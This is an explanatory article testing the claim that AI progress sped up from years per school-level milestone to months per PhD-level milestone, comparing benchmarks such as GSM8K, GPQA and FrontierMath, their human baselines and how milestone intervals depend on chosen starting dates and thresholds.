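# Has AI progress sped up from years per milestone to months? School-level tests, PhD-level tests and how to measure the pace

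## What does the claim say, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Companies that build artificial intelligence judge their systems largely by tests, and they often describe the results in terms of school, comparing one system's arithmetic to a twelve-year-old's and a later system's chemistry answers to those of someone with a doctorate. Such descriptions have led to a common claim that AI took years to reach the level of a middle-school pupil (roughly ages 11 to 14 in the United States) and then only months to reach PhD level. People usually repeat it as evidence that progress is speeding up. The claim seems to have no single author and has many versions, some about how good the systems are and others about how quickly they are improving.

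Most versions of the claim are about large language models, programs trained first to predict the next word in huge quantities of text and then to answer questions. People usually measure progress by OpenAI's numbered series: GPT-2 (2019), GPT-3 (2020), GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025).

### Who has made the claim

Two of the best-known comparisons of successive AI models to school levels date from June 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of Situational Awareness, a long essay on where AI was heading. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, made the other in a public conversation at Dartmouth's engineering school, which Golec (2024) described in *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a third on 6 August 2025, when he told journalists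 that GPT-5 felt like a PhD-level expert in any topic (Fortune, 2025). BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* gives the lower levels in his comparison.

| System | Aschenbrenner | Murati | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | preschooler | – | – |
| GPT-3 (2020) | elementary schooler | toddler | high school student |
| GPT-4 (2023) | smart high schooler | smart high schooler | college student |
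| Next step | perhaps PhD or expert, by 2027 | PhD, for specific tasks | PhD-level expert in any topic (GPT-5) |

These three people compare GPT-3 to anything from a toddler to a high school student, and two of them were leading the company that built it. Aschenbrenner called the comparison with human intelligence flawed but informative. Murati qualified hers with "for specific tasks", but a post on X that Digital Trends reproduced left those words out.

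None of the three ladders speeds up from years per step to months. When an interviewer asked Murati how soon PhD level would come, she answered "A year and a half, let's say", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*. That pointed to the end of 2025, which puts about three years between toddler and high schooler on her ladder and a little under three between high schooler and PhD. Aschenbrenner's steps take one year, then three, then up to four. Altman's take about three years and then nearly two and a half.

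The claim's figure of "months" comes from remarks about tests. Aschenbrenner wrote that widely used tests once took decades to crack and now seemed to take "mere months". Blockchain News' *AI Benchmark Useful Lifetime Now Measured in Months* reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said on 12 December 2025 that benchmarks stay useful for a matter of months. In a 2026 interview, which the journalist Alex Kantrowitz published as *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said that OpenAI was "moving out of testing on benchmarks" towards feedback from real use.

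Later versions of the claim combine the two strands. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, from October 2026, starts with an OpenAI model that five years earlier had scored 55% on arithmetic problems a bright middle-school student should be able to solve, just behind a group of children aged nine to twelve. It ends with an OpenAI model that, by Mint's account, had solved several hundred open problems in mathematics. In a post of November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, started from December 2024, when models came close to full marks on a hard contest for high-school students, and ended 23 months later with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had stood for over 150 years. An Anthropic mathematician had announced that proof on 20 November, after working on it with the company's model Claude. Specialists in computer-checked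 proofs confirmed it, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (虎嗅网, 2026), while the institute that keeps the official list of such problems still listed it as unsolved.

### A test with ten questions

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Suppose, for example, that in January 2021 some teachers publish a test of ten questions, with one mark for each right answer.

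The first system to take the test gets 3. In January 2022 another gets 6, and that June a cheaper one gets 5. The June result leaves the *frontier score*, the best score any system has reached by a given date, at 6. The teachers also give the test to a class of thirteen-year-olds, without calculators, and the class average of 7 is a *human baseline*. It holds for those pupils under those conditions, and they might have averaged 9 with calculators.

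Someone has to decide what "middle-school level" means. If it means beating the class, the threshold is 7. A system scores 8 in January 2023, so that is the *milestone*, the first date on which the frontier score passes the threshold. With a threshold of 9, the milestone would have come later, even with the same systems.

An *interval* is the time from a stated starting point to a milestone, and it is meaningless without that starting point. This milestone can correctly be said to have taken two years, counting from the publication of the test, one year, counting from the system that scored 6, or more than sixty-six years, counting from the summer of 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth gave the field its start.

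By July 2023 three systems score 10. One of them may be far more able than the others, but this test can no longer tell them apart. Researchers call this *saturation*. The benchmark's *lifetime*, from publication to saturation, is thirty months. On the harder test that follows, the best system scores 4. The drop from 10 to 4 doesn't mean that AI has got worse, because the scores come from different tests. This problem recurs throughout the subject. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, each new benchmark starts a new line on the chart, and the lines do not join into one long trend.

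### Level, rate and acceleration

Elon Musk said in July 2025 that his company's chatbot Grok was "better than PhD level in everything". Kevin Weil, who leads OpenAI's science team, made a more careful claim in January 2026, backed by results on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI manager Weil* reported that GPT-4 had scored 39% and human experts about 70%, while GPT-5.2 scored 92% by OpenAI's own count. Both claims are about the level AI has reached, and Weil's numbers would be just as impressive by that standard if AI had taken twenty years to get there.

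Rate is the amount of progress per unit of time, and a high rate can be steady. Aschenbrenner is the clearest case, because his chapter argues from straight lines, although people often read him as predicting acceleration. He counted in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computing power that went into leading models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms added roughly another half, for a tenfold yearly gain in "effective compute". He also made an allowance for removing obvious handicaps, such as a model's lack of tools. From this he expected a second jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to take another four years, which would be a steady pace.

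AI progress looks dizzying partly because of the choice of scale. A quantity that grows tenfold every year makes a straight line on a logarithmic axis (1, 10, 100) and an ever steeper curve on a linear one (1, 2, 3). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told Mint that people, including himself and his colleagues, are "really bad at internalizing exponentials". The steep curve gives the impression of acceleration every year, but the line on the logarithmic chart bends upward only if each tenfold gain takes less time than the last.

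Matt Shumer, who runs an AI startup, wrote in February 2026 that AI had improved steadily for years until new techniques in 2025 made progress faster, and then faster again. He said that each new model beat the last by a wider margin and arrived after a shorter wait, in an essay reproduced in Twyman's *Something Big Is Happening For Sure* (2026). That would be acceleration if the margins were all measured in the same unit, but Shumer gave no unit. His evidence in the essay's opening was mostly what had happened to his own job. ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports that Altman told an audience in Las Vegas on 1 December 2026 that progress had accelerated that year and would do so again in 2027. He was talking about his own products at a partner's conference, which is a reason to want a measurement.

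Insiders disagree too. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called recent progress "surprisingly slow", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. He expected larger improvements ahead, and by November 2026 he was writing of a possible "avalanche" in AI research around 2027. 虎嗅网 noted that METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, measured the recent growth of Anthropic's models at 1.9 times the earlier trend.

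The school version of the claim cannot by itself settle whether AI progress has sped up. If AI gained exactly 10 points every year on a single scale of ability, with middle-school level at 40 points and PhD level at 45, it would go from one to the other in six months at a constant pace.

| Time since the start | Ability | Pace, points per year | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 10 | |
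| 2 years | 20 | 10 | |
| 3 years | 30 | 10 | |
| 4 years | 40 | 10 | middle-school level |
| 4 years 6 months | 45 | 10 | PhD level |
| 5 years | 50 | 10 | |

A system that starts at zero and gains 10 points a year reaches school level, set at 40 points, after four years and PhD level, set at 45, six months later, with no change in pace. If PhD level were set at 80 points instead, the second step would also take four years. The second step can be shorter than the first even when progress slows. If the pace halved after year four, the system would take one year to go from 40 to 45 points, still only a quarter of the time the first step took. Progress can also seem to slow when it is speeding up. If PhD level were set at 140 points and the pace doubled after year four, the second step would take five years, a year longer than the first.

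The real milestones may be close together. Aschenbrenner notes that on many standardized exams, scores rose from well below the median test-taker with GPT-3.5 to near the top of the human range with GPT-4, about a year later. That could mean progress was very fast that year, but it could equally mean that mediocre and excellent humans are only a short distance apart on the scale.

### What the claim needs

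The intervals can measure acceleration only if "middle-school level" and "PhD level" mean comparable things. They roughly do in people, because knowledge and problem-solving in the human brain improve together "from birth to adulthood", as Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, wrote when he coined the term "jagged intelligence" for AI's mix of brilliance and stupidity. The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* describes a software engineer who told several leading chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. They advised him to walk, months after AI systems had solved five of six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A teacher who knows a thirteen-year-old's school year can infer a good deal about what else the child can do, but a chatbot's exam result doesn't support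 the same inference. For this reason, a reply to Aschenbrenner in the online magazine Lawfare, from August 2024, listed the "bright high schooler" as the first leap of faith in his argument. The objection is fair against any ladder of general intelligence, but it has less force against a claim that stays within one subject and names its tests, as Mint's largely does.

The two intervals also have to start from the same kind of event. In the table above, the four years run from zero ability and the six months from the previous milestone, so only the first figure includes the groundwork. If someone had published the middle-school test at the end of year three, counting from publication would shrink the first interval from four years to one, with the same systems and the same pace. A claim that times the school milestone from the early days of the field and the PhD milestone from the launch of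 a test can therefore show a speed-up even if the pace never changed.

The scores also have to reflect ability, and sometimes they have not. Second Thoughts points out that by 2018 language models were beating humans on a reading comprehension benchmark while remaining useless for most tasks. In October 2025, Weil and other senior people at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to several unsolved mathematical problems. The Decoder reports that they deleted their posts after mathematicians pointed out that the model had found existing solutions in old papers. Carissa Véliz of the Institute for Ethics in AI raised a broader doubt when GPT-5 launched, telling the BBC that such systems only mimic human reasoning. That may be true, but it matters less for the pace of progress than for the level AI has reached. If scores overstate AI's ability by the same amount at both milestones, and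 progress is steady, AI appears to reach both too early by the same amount of time, so the time between them doesn't change. But if the overstatement grows between milestones, it accounts for part of the apparent acceleration.

The hardest requirement to meet is a known distance between the milestones, since a rate is a distance divided by a time and the claim includes only the times. The years a person spends in school can't serve as that distance. Getting from middle school to a doctorate takes about fifteen years because of how people learn and how universities arrange their degrees, and there is no reason for the steps to be spaced the same way for a machine. Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude do form a proper scale, with a unit and a zero, but they measure what goes into a model, and he had to match them to school levels to turn them into a scale of ability.

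## What do tests at middle-school and PhD level measure?

The levels in the claim come from tests that nobody designed to form a single scale. Seven of these tests come up often when people compare AI with pupils or PhDs. Different groups made them for different purposes, and some groups never gave their test to the people whose level it is said to represent.

The table lists the tests in rough order of school level. The *chance score* is the average score from random guessing. A score of 40% means much less on a test with four options per question than on one where the system has to produce its own answer.

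| Test | Questions used for scoring | Form of answer | Chance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Regents science, grade 8 (as used in 2019) | 119 | one of four options | 25% |
| GSM8K (2021) | about 1,000 | a number | near zero |
| MATH (2021) | 5,000 | a number or formula | near zero |
| MMLU (2020) | 14,079 | one of four options | 25% |
| GPQA (2023) | 448, including 198 in its "Diamond" subset | one of four options | 25% |
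| Humanity's Last Exam (2025) | 2,500 | a short answer, or for 24% of questions one of five or more options | under 5% |
| FrontierMath (2024) | several hundred | a number or other exact answer | near zero |

### Middle-school tests

The Regents science exam is the only one of the seven tests that schools give to children. New York State sets it for pupils finishing eighth grade, at thirteen or fourteen. One question is about what happens to the particles in a block of iron as it melts (they move faster). In 2014 the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle began building Aristo, a program to answer such questions. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) reported that Aristo got 91.6% of them right.

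That score covers only about a quarter of the exam. Clark and colleagues left out every question with a diagram, roughly 70% of the eighth-grade questions, and then the few others that needed a written answer. Their project was about language, so they had a reason to skip diagrams, but a pupil who skipped the same questions would almost certainly have failed. They also give no average score for pupils. The closest human baseline is the state's marking scheme, in which 65% meets the standard and 85% earns a distinction, but those marks combine the whole exam with laboratory work. Clark and colleagues call their comparison "somewhat loose".

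GSM8K is a set of 8,500 arithmetic word problems, about a thousand of them for testing and the rest for training. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues built it at OpenAI with paid freelancers and described it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Each problem takes two to eight steps to solve. In one, six people at a party have three 12-packs of soda. Three people drink three cans each, two drink four each and one drinks five. The solver has to work out how many cans are left, which is 14.

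The middle-school label comes from a sentence in the paper: "A bright middle school student should be able to solve every problem." This states the designers' aim, and Cobbe and colleagues report no test of students. OpenAI's announcement of the benchmark mentioned a small sample of children who scored 60%. These seem to be the nine-to-twelve-year-olds in Mint's article, most of whom were too young for middle school. The other human figure for GSM8K measures speed. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) describes an exercise in which 14 people had 15 minutes to solve as many of the problems as they could, with a reward that depended on the number solved. They averaged about four.

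"Middle-school level" on GSM8K could mean 60%, which some younger children scored, or nearly 100%, which the designers expected of a bright pupil. The date of the milestone depends on which score you choose.

### Between school and university

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, took the 12,500 problems in MATH from American high-school mathematics competitions. The test is harder than its frequent description as a "high-school test" suggests, because ordinary classroom methods don't solve most of the problems. One of the easier ones is to count the different pairs of marbles Tom can pick from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow ones (seven).

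Its human baseline comes from six university students, who each had an hour to do 20 of the problems without a calculator. They got 8, 13, 14, 15, 18 and 18 right. One of the two who got 18 was a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, who lost marks only through arithmetic errors. The student who got 8 was doing a PhD in computer science and did not especially like mathematics. Six people are too few for a reliable average, but a PhD student scoring 40% on a high-school test shows the problem with labelling tests by level of education.

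*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a broader test of nearly 16,000 questions that students collected from practice exams and other free online sources. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. In one of the legal questions, a salesman ignores a warning sign, drives over an explosive charge in a hermit's driveway and seeks damages for his injuries.

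Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay, scored 34.5% on MMLU, less than ten points above chance. The MMLU paper estimates that experts would score 89.8%. For subjects with a real exam where the performance of the top 5% of candidates was known, it used that figure, which was around 87% for the American medical licensing exams. For the rest, it used what it calls an educated guess. No one is an expert in all 57 subjects, so the estimate describes an imaginary panel with a different specialist for each. MMLU also mixes elementary and professional questions, so an average score doesn't correspond to a school level. Two systems can both score 60% by correctly answering quite different mixtures of easy and hard questions.

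### PhD-level tests

GPQA has the best human baseline of the seven. David Rein and colleagues published it in November 2023, with 448 biology, physics and chemistry questions written by people who had a PhD in the subject or were working towards one. In one published example, the task is to pick the main cause of death of an embryo formed from the sperm of one species and the egg of another with the same number of chromosomes.

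Other specialists in the same field then scored 65% on the questions, or 74% after the team discounted mistakes the specialists later recognized. Skilled non-experts, mostly people with similar training in a different field, scored 34%, even though they had free use of the web and spent over half an hour on each question on average. A biologist with a doctorate would therefore score closer to guessing than to "PhD level" on the physics questions.

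Most recent claims, including Kevin Weil's comparison in January 2026, use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that specialists tended to get right and most non-experts got wrong. Because the questions were selected using these answers, scoring the same answers on the subset overstates the specialists' ability and understates the non-experts'. OpenAI avoided this problem in 2024 by recruiting new experts with PhDs, who scored about 70%. It tested them to compare them with its own model, and published little about how many people took part or how long they had.

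Humanity's Last Exam covers more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, organized it. Nearly a thousand people contributed questions and could win up to $5,000 per question. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe the selection in *Humanity's Last Exam*. Contributors first had to show that several leading models failed on a question. After more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions passed this stage and went to reviewers with graduate degrees. The final set has 2,500 questions.

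One question in Humanity's Last Exam is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Few people know the answer, but anyone who does can give it without reasoning. Phan and colleagues write that their questions usually require graduate-level expertise or knowledge of very specific topics, such as historical details, trivia and local customs. The organizers set the difficulty against the AI models of the time by filtering out questions that such models got right. As a result, GPT-4o initially scored 2.7%, less than it could have got by guessing on the multiple-choice questions. The main results include no human score, which would be hard to obtain because almost every subject would need a different expert.

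FrontierMath comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. More than 70 mathematicians contributed unpublished problems, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025), and OpenAI paid for the work. FrontierMath's lower tiers run from undergraduate level to about the level of a new postdoctoral researcher. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes Epoch's description of the top tier, Tier 4, as 50 problems "crafted as short-term research projects by professors and postdocs".

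The problem writers also had to make the answers hard to guess, a requirement that *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls "guessproofness". In one published sample, the solver is given a few properties of a degree-19 polynomial and has to work out its value at 19, which is a 25-digit number.

In 2025 Epoch invited about forty people, from strong mathematics students to specialists, to try 23 FrontierMath problems in teams of four or five. They had four and a half hours and could use the internet. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one of the eight teams. A team that attempted every problem had less than twelve minutes for each, so the scores reflect what good mathematicians can do in an afternoon more than what they can do with enough time. They are still useful, but only as lower bounds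 on mathematicians' ability.

### Who can answer, and what a PhD requires

In all these cases, "PhD-level" describes people, usually those who wrote the questions or those who can answer them. *Riemann-Bench* (2026), a typical example, has 25 problems in "PhD-level research mathematics". The evidence for the label is that professors, graduate students and olympiad medallists with PhDs came across the problems in their own research. Surge, the data company behind the benchmark, had earlier helped to build GSM8K, a test at the school end of the supposed scale.

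To earn a doctorate, a student spends years on a problem that nobody has solved, works out which parts of it are worth pursuing, and persuades examiners that the result is both new and right. With a test question, someone else has already chosen the problem and knows the answer. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a high score on their own exam would show expert-level performance on closed questions but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities".

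Even the hardest mathematics tests do not fully assess the work mathematicians do. Yang-Hui He, who wrote some of the FrontierMath problems, points out in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that the benchmark doesn't check proofs, which are what mathematicians publish. The 25-digit answer rules out a lucky guess, but a system can still find the right number by spotting a pattern, without establishing why it is right. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* raises this doubt about mathematics benchmarks in general. Tier 4 problems come closest to research, since they resemble small research projects, but marking still depends on the final answer.

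Having a PhD does not reliably predict who does well. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark that mixes olympiad, graduate and research problems, compared five teams of five people on 79 of its problems. A team of mathematics majors with experience of the International Mathematical Olympiad came first, ahead of the team of researchers with PhDs. There was only one team of researchers, which included some computer scientists, and a different mixture of problems might have reversed the result. Still, olympiad contestants, unlike most researchers, practise solving problems quickly and accurately under exam conditions.

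### School grades and the order of learning

A school-grade label works for children because they learn in a fairly fixed order. A medical student who can answer biochemistry questions can almost certainly do multi-step arithmetic, since no one gets into medical school without it. An AI model trained on the internet learns from biochemistry and arithmetic textbooks together, and it doesn't have to master arithmetic first.

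When Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 on MMLU in 2020, it did better on some college subjects than on elementary mathematics. It scored 47.4% on college medicine and 35.0% on college mathematics, but only 29.9% on elementary mathematics, barely above chance. It gave the correct rule for the order of operations but calculated (1 + 1) × 2 as 3. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that it picked up facts more easily than procedures.

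GPT-3 is only one early model, and tests that are harder for people are sometimes harder for AI too. Aristo scored a little over 83% on twelfth-grade science questions and did better on eighth-grade ones. Both sets cover the same subject in the same format, so the twelfth-grade questions may simply have required more of the same knowledge and skills. The human order of difficulty is least reliable when the subject or the kind of question changes between levels, as it does between GSM8K and GPQA. GSM8K requires several careful steps but almost no specialist knowledge, while GPQA requires a great deal of specialist knowledge, along with reasoning that varies from question to question.

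Tests for children also leave out skills that children find too easy to be worth testing. Clark and colleagues gave Aristo simple stories, such as one in which Daniel picks up a football, drops it and then gets the milk, and asked how many objects he was holding. Aristo scored 6%. It tended to choose "three", which was rarely right, so the score exaggerates how badly it counted. Still, Aristo scored over 90% on eighth-grade science questions without being able to do something most five-year-olds can.

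American schools have made a similar mistake with children. Many standardized tests report a *grade equivalent*. A grade equivalent of 8.0, for example, means that a pupil's score matches the typical score of pupils at the start of eighth grade. If a ten-year-old gets 8.0 on a fifth-grade mathematics test, she did as well on fifth-grade mathematics as a typical eighth-grader would. The test didn't cover eighth-grade mathematics, and she may never have seen any algebra. Her parents may still conclude that she could join an eighth-grade class, a reading that specialists in educational measurement have warned against for decades.

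Grade equivalents are also poor units for measuring the gap between two AI systems, because a "year" of progress varies in size with age. Children's reading improves far more between first and second grade than between eighth and ninth. The grade labels on AI tests have weaker support than those on school tests. Publishers of school tests try them on large samples of pupils before attaching a grade to a score, whereas the comparable evidence for GSM8K comes from one small group of children, mostly below the grade in question.

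### What the tests are good for

The tests are still useful, mainly because their answers can be checked. Anyone with access to the model can repeat the measurement, and nobody has to judge whether a chatbot sounds like a PhD student, which is roughly what the ladders from Altman and Murati required. The best AI system in 2016 scored 59.3% on the eighth-grade science questions, so Aristo's result was a real gain on the same kind of question under the same marking rule, whether or not the label is accurate.

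Human scores, where they exist, help readers interpret a system's score, and GPQA is the best example. A system that scores 90% on it without the web has outscored both specialists in the field and highly educated people from neighbouring fields who had half an hour and a search engine. That falls well short of a doctorate, but someone who wants answers to difficult science questions has good reason to care about it.

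Scores also predict performance beyond the questions on the test. Clark and colleagues ran Aristo on the eighth-grade exams from 2017 to 2019, which did not exist when the project started and were not in its data, and it averaged 93.3%. They then changed questions so that the right answer flipped, for instance by swapping "positive" for "negative". Aristo earned a point only if it got both versions right, which a guesser would do a quarter of the time, and it scored 67%. Its exam score therefore reflected some skill with language as well as recall, though that skill was uneven. A high exam score alone is weak evidence of how well a system would do paid work.

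### Rating the questions instead of the test

If one label for a whole test hides too much, a natural remedy is to describe each question separately. Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, do this with a system called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". They rate a question on 18 scales, most of which run from 0, for no demand at all, to 5 or above. Some scales are about knowledge of a field, and on these the steps follow the school system:

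| Level | Where people typically acquire the knowledge |
|---|---|
| 1 | elementary school |
| 2 | middle school |
| 3 | high school |
| 4 | undergraduate study |
| 5 | graduate study or beyond |

Other scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention, and understanding what other people think. The hummingbird question would presumably score high for knowledge of biology and low for reasoning, and GSM8K's soda problem the other way round. The labels "PhD-level" and "middle-school" don't show that difference.

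The team used a language model to rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks on the scales, and compared its ratings with people's on a sample. They then used each AI system's right and wrong answers to build a profile of its abilities. Roughly, a system has ability 4 on a scale if it gets half the level 4 questions right, provided that those questions demand no more than level 4 on any other scale. Adding another system to the comparison does not change a system's result.

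*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) shows how researchers can use the ratings to find out what a benchmark tests and to predict whether a particular system will get a particular question right. Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks don't measure quite what their makers claim. Some supposed tests of reasoning also depend on specialist knowledge, for example, and others leave out part of the ability in their name. The ratings predicted success at least as well as other methods did, and were more reliable on unfamiliar kinds of question.

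The profiles also suggest that different abilities can improve for different reasons. Ability on the knowledge scales rose mostly with model size, while logical reasoning improved most in models that work through a problem at length before they answer. A timeline that runs from an arithmetic test to a science test may therefore measure one kind of improvement at the first milestone and another at the second, which a single school label doesn't show.

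ADeLe also has limits. None of the questions in its first version has a rating above 5, so the strongest systems' scores are based on questions well within their ability. The questions are text only, and the systems answered them without tools. The method for calculating abilities can also attribute a failure to the wrong ability. If a question needs level 4 mathematics and level 3 biology, and a system fails because of the biology, the failure counts against its mathematics.

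The steps between levels are a more serious problem for the claim about pace. The knowledge scales still run from elementary school to graduate study, so within each subject they keep the human order of learning that made the old labels doubtful. Peter Romero and colleagues have begun to tie the scales to the performance of people around the world, but their sample is far from representative of the world's population and the extrapolation is shaky. Even a good human anchor would not make the step from level 2 to level 3 equal to the step from 4 to 5. Only the scale for how long a task would take a competent person has a natural unit, and most of its steps represent about a tenfold increase in time.

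## How long did each milestone take when all are timed in the same way?

People who make this claim usually count the "years" from the start of a research effort and the "months" from the day a test was published. Changing the starting point can by itself turn an interval of months into one of decades.

### Four starting dates for one science exam

The eighth-grade Regents exam is the clearest example of how a milestone's length depends on the starting date. The Allen Institute started Aristo in 2014, when the program scored well below 50% even on fourth-grade questions. It reported a score of 91.6% on the eighth-grade questions in September 2019, more than five years after the project began. But Clark and colleagues describe Aristo as a step in an older effort to build a machine that can read a textbook chapter and answer the questions at the end. That goal dates from the 1970s, and the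 computer scientist Raj Reddy took it up again in a 1988 address to other AI researchers, 31 years before Aristo's eighth-grade result.

The institute also ran a public contest, which gives a third date. Schoenick, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge*, report that 780 teams took part between October 2015 and February 2016. The 5,083 questions came from private providers rather than the Regents exam, but they were for the same grade and also had four options each. A program that only searched Wikipedia scored 40.7%. The winner, Chaim Linhart, scored 59.31%, mostly through better searching. All three prizewinners thought that scoring 80% or more would take deeper reasoning about what the questions meant. Aristo's 91.6% came just under four years after the contest opened.

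The last candidate for the start date is March 2018, when the institute published ARC, a larger set of school science questions that includes the eighth-grade Regents ones. Counted from then, the milestone took 18 months.

People time PhD-level tests from publication, and only the 2018 date matches that method. The resulting 18 months leaves out most of the effort on Aristo, whose builders had already worked on such questions for four years. The usual figure for GPQA also leaves out earlier work, because OpenAI had been building language models for years before GPQA existed.

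The same thing happens in arithmetic. *Mathematics, Word Problems, Common Sense, and Artificial Intelligence* traces AI's attempts at word problems back to STUDENT, a program that Daniel Bobrow wrote in 1964. GPT-4 passed 90% on GSM8K in March 2023, 59 years after STUDENT and 17 months after GSM8K was published.

Both levels can also be timed from the start of the research. In science, Aristo took more than five years to reach middle-school level, and another five years passed before an AI model outscored PhDs on GPQA, in September 2024. The gap between the levels falls to 18 months if the school test is GSM8K, which is labelled "middle school" just as the Regents questions are. AI passed 90% on GSM8K three and a half years later than on the Regents questions.

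### The intervals from publication

Each interval in the table starts in the month the test became available as an AI benchmark. "By" marks the latest possible date, since another system may have passed the threshold earlier.

| Test | Published | Best score around then | Human baseline passed | 90% passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regents science, grade 8 | March 2018 | 59% (in 2016, on similar questions) | no pupils' score | September 2019 (18 months) |
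| MMLU | September 2020 | 44% | by September 2024 (48 months) | by September 2024 (48 months) |
| MATH | March 2021 | 7% | by March 2023 (24 months) or by September 2024 (42 months), depending on the person | by September 2024 (42 months) |
| GSM8K | October 2021 | 55% | by March 2023 (17 months) | March 2023 (17 months) |
| GPQA | November 2023 | about 40% | September 2024 (10 months) | between October 2025 and January 2026 (23 to 26 months) |
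| FrontierMath | November 2024 | 2% | by August 2025 (9 months) | not by September 2025 (best score 25%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | about 5% | no human score | not by October 2025 (best score about 25%) |

The milestones of March 2023 come mainly from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and those of September 2024 from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. The date for 90% on GPQA is a range because the best score in Epoch AI's own runs up to September 2025 was 87%, for xAI's Grok 4, and by January 2026 Kevin Weil was citing 92% for GPT-5.2.

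The human baseline for MMLU is the estimated expert score of 89.8%, which is so close to 90% that the two milestones coincide. For FrontierMath, the baseline is the average team's score of 19%. GPT-5 scored 25% in August 2025, but on a different selection of problems, so the nine-month figure for FrontierMath is only rough.

From top to bottom, the completed intervals in the last column are 18, 48, 42 and 17 months, and about two years. They do not shorten steadily, and the PhD-level test took longer to reach 90% than either middle-school test. The human-baseline column looks more like the popular claim, with the longest intervals near the top and the shortest near the bottom. The same tests and systems therefore give a different impression depending on whether the threshold is 90% or the human baseline.

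### GSM8K and GPQA side by side

GSM8K and GPQA are the best main example because people often use them to represent the school level and the PhD level, and their dates are fairly clear.

OpenAI published GSM8K in October 2021 along with a new method for solving it. The system wrote 100 candidate solutions to each problem, and a second model, trained to recognize correct work, picked one. According to OpenAI's announcement, this got 55% of a sample of problems right, nearly twice the score of a version of GPT-3 that was trained on the problems but had no second model. Cobbe and colleagues estimated, using what they called a naive extrapolation, that without the new method a model would need 10^16 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to reach 80%. That is more than 50,000 times as many as GPT-3's 175 billion.

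Seventeen months later GPT-4 scored 92.0%. OpenAI had included part of GSM8K's training set in GPT-4's training data. This was legitimate, because GSM8K's makers published that set for training, but it gave GPT-4 an advantage and makes the score a weaker measure of general ability. The best earlier system that OpenAI listed had also trained specifically for such problems, and it scored 87.3%. That was only 2.7 points below the 90% threshold, and a threshold of 85% would have put the milestone earlier.

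On GPQA, the best systems scored about 40% when the test came out, and o1 scored 77.3% ten months later. OpenAI's experts scored just under 70%, according to excerpts from *Nature* on the website Human Progress. o1 also beat both figures for GPQA's original specialists, 65% and 74%, so the date when AI passed human experts doesn't depend much on which human figure one uses.

So the interval fell from 17 months to 10, or by about 40%, a much smaller drop than the one from Aristo's five years to GPQA's ten months. Scores rose by similar amounts, 37 percentage points on GSM8K and about the same on GPQA, though a point on one test may not represent the same gain in ability as a point on the other.

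Even this comparison isn't quite like for like, because it measures the time to reach 92% on GSM8K but roughly 70% on GPQA. If the threshold is 90% for both, GSM8K took 17 months and the PhD-level GPQA took 23 to 26. If the threshold is the human baseline, the interval for GSM8K may have been very short, because OpenAI's new system began at 55%, only five points behind the children in the company's sample. AI could have caught up with them well before March 2023, in which case it might have taken no longer to match the children than to match the experts on GPQA.

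A good argument against using 90% for both tests is that some questions on any test are wrong or ambiguous, which makes the highest scores harder to reach. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems had serious errors. For GPQA, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fitted curves to the frontier score over time, and the best-fitting curve levelled off at 92%. If that is about right, 90% is close to the highest score a system can get on GPQA.

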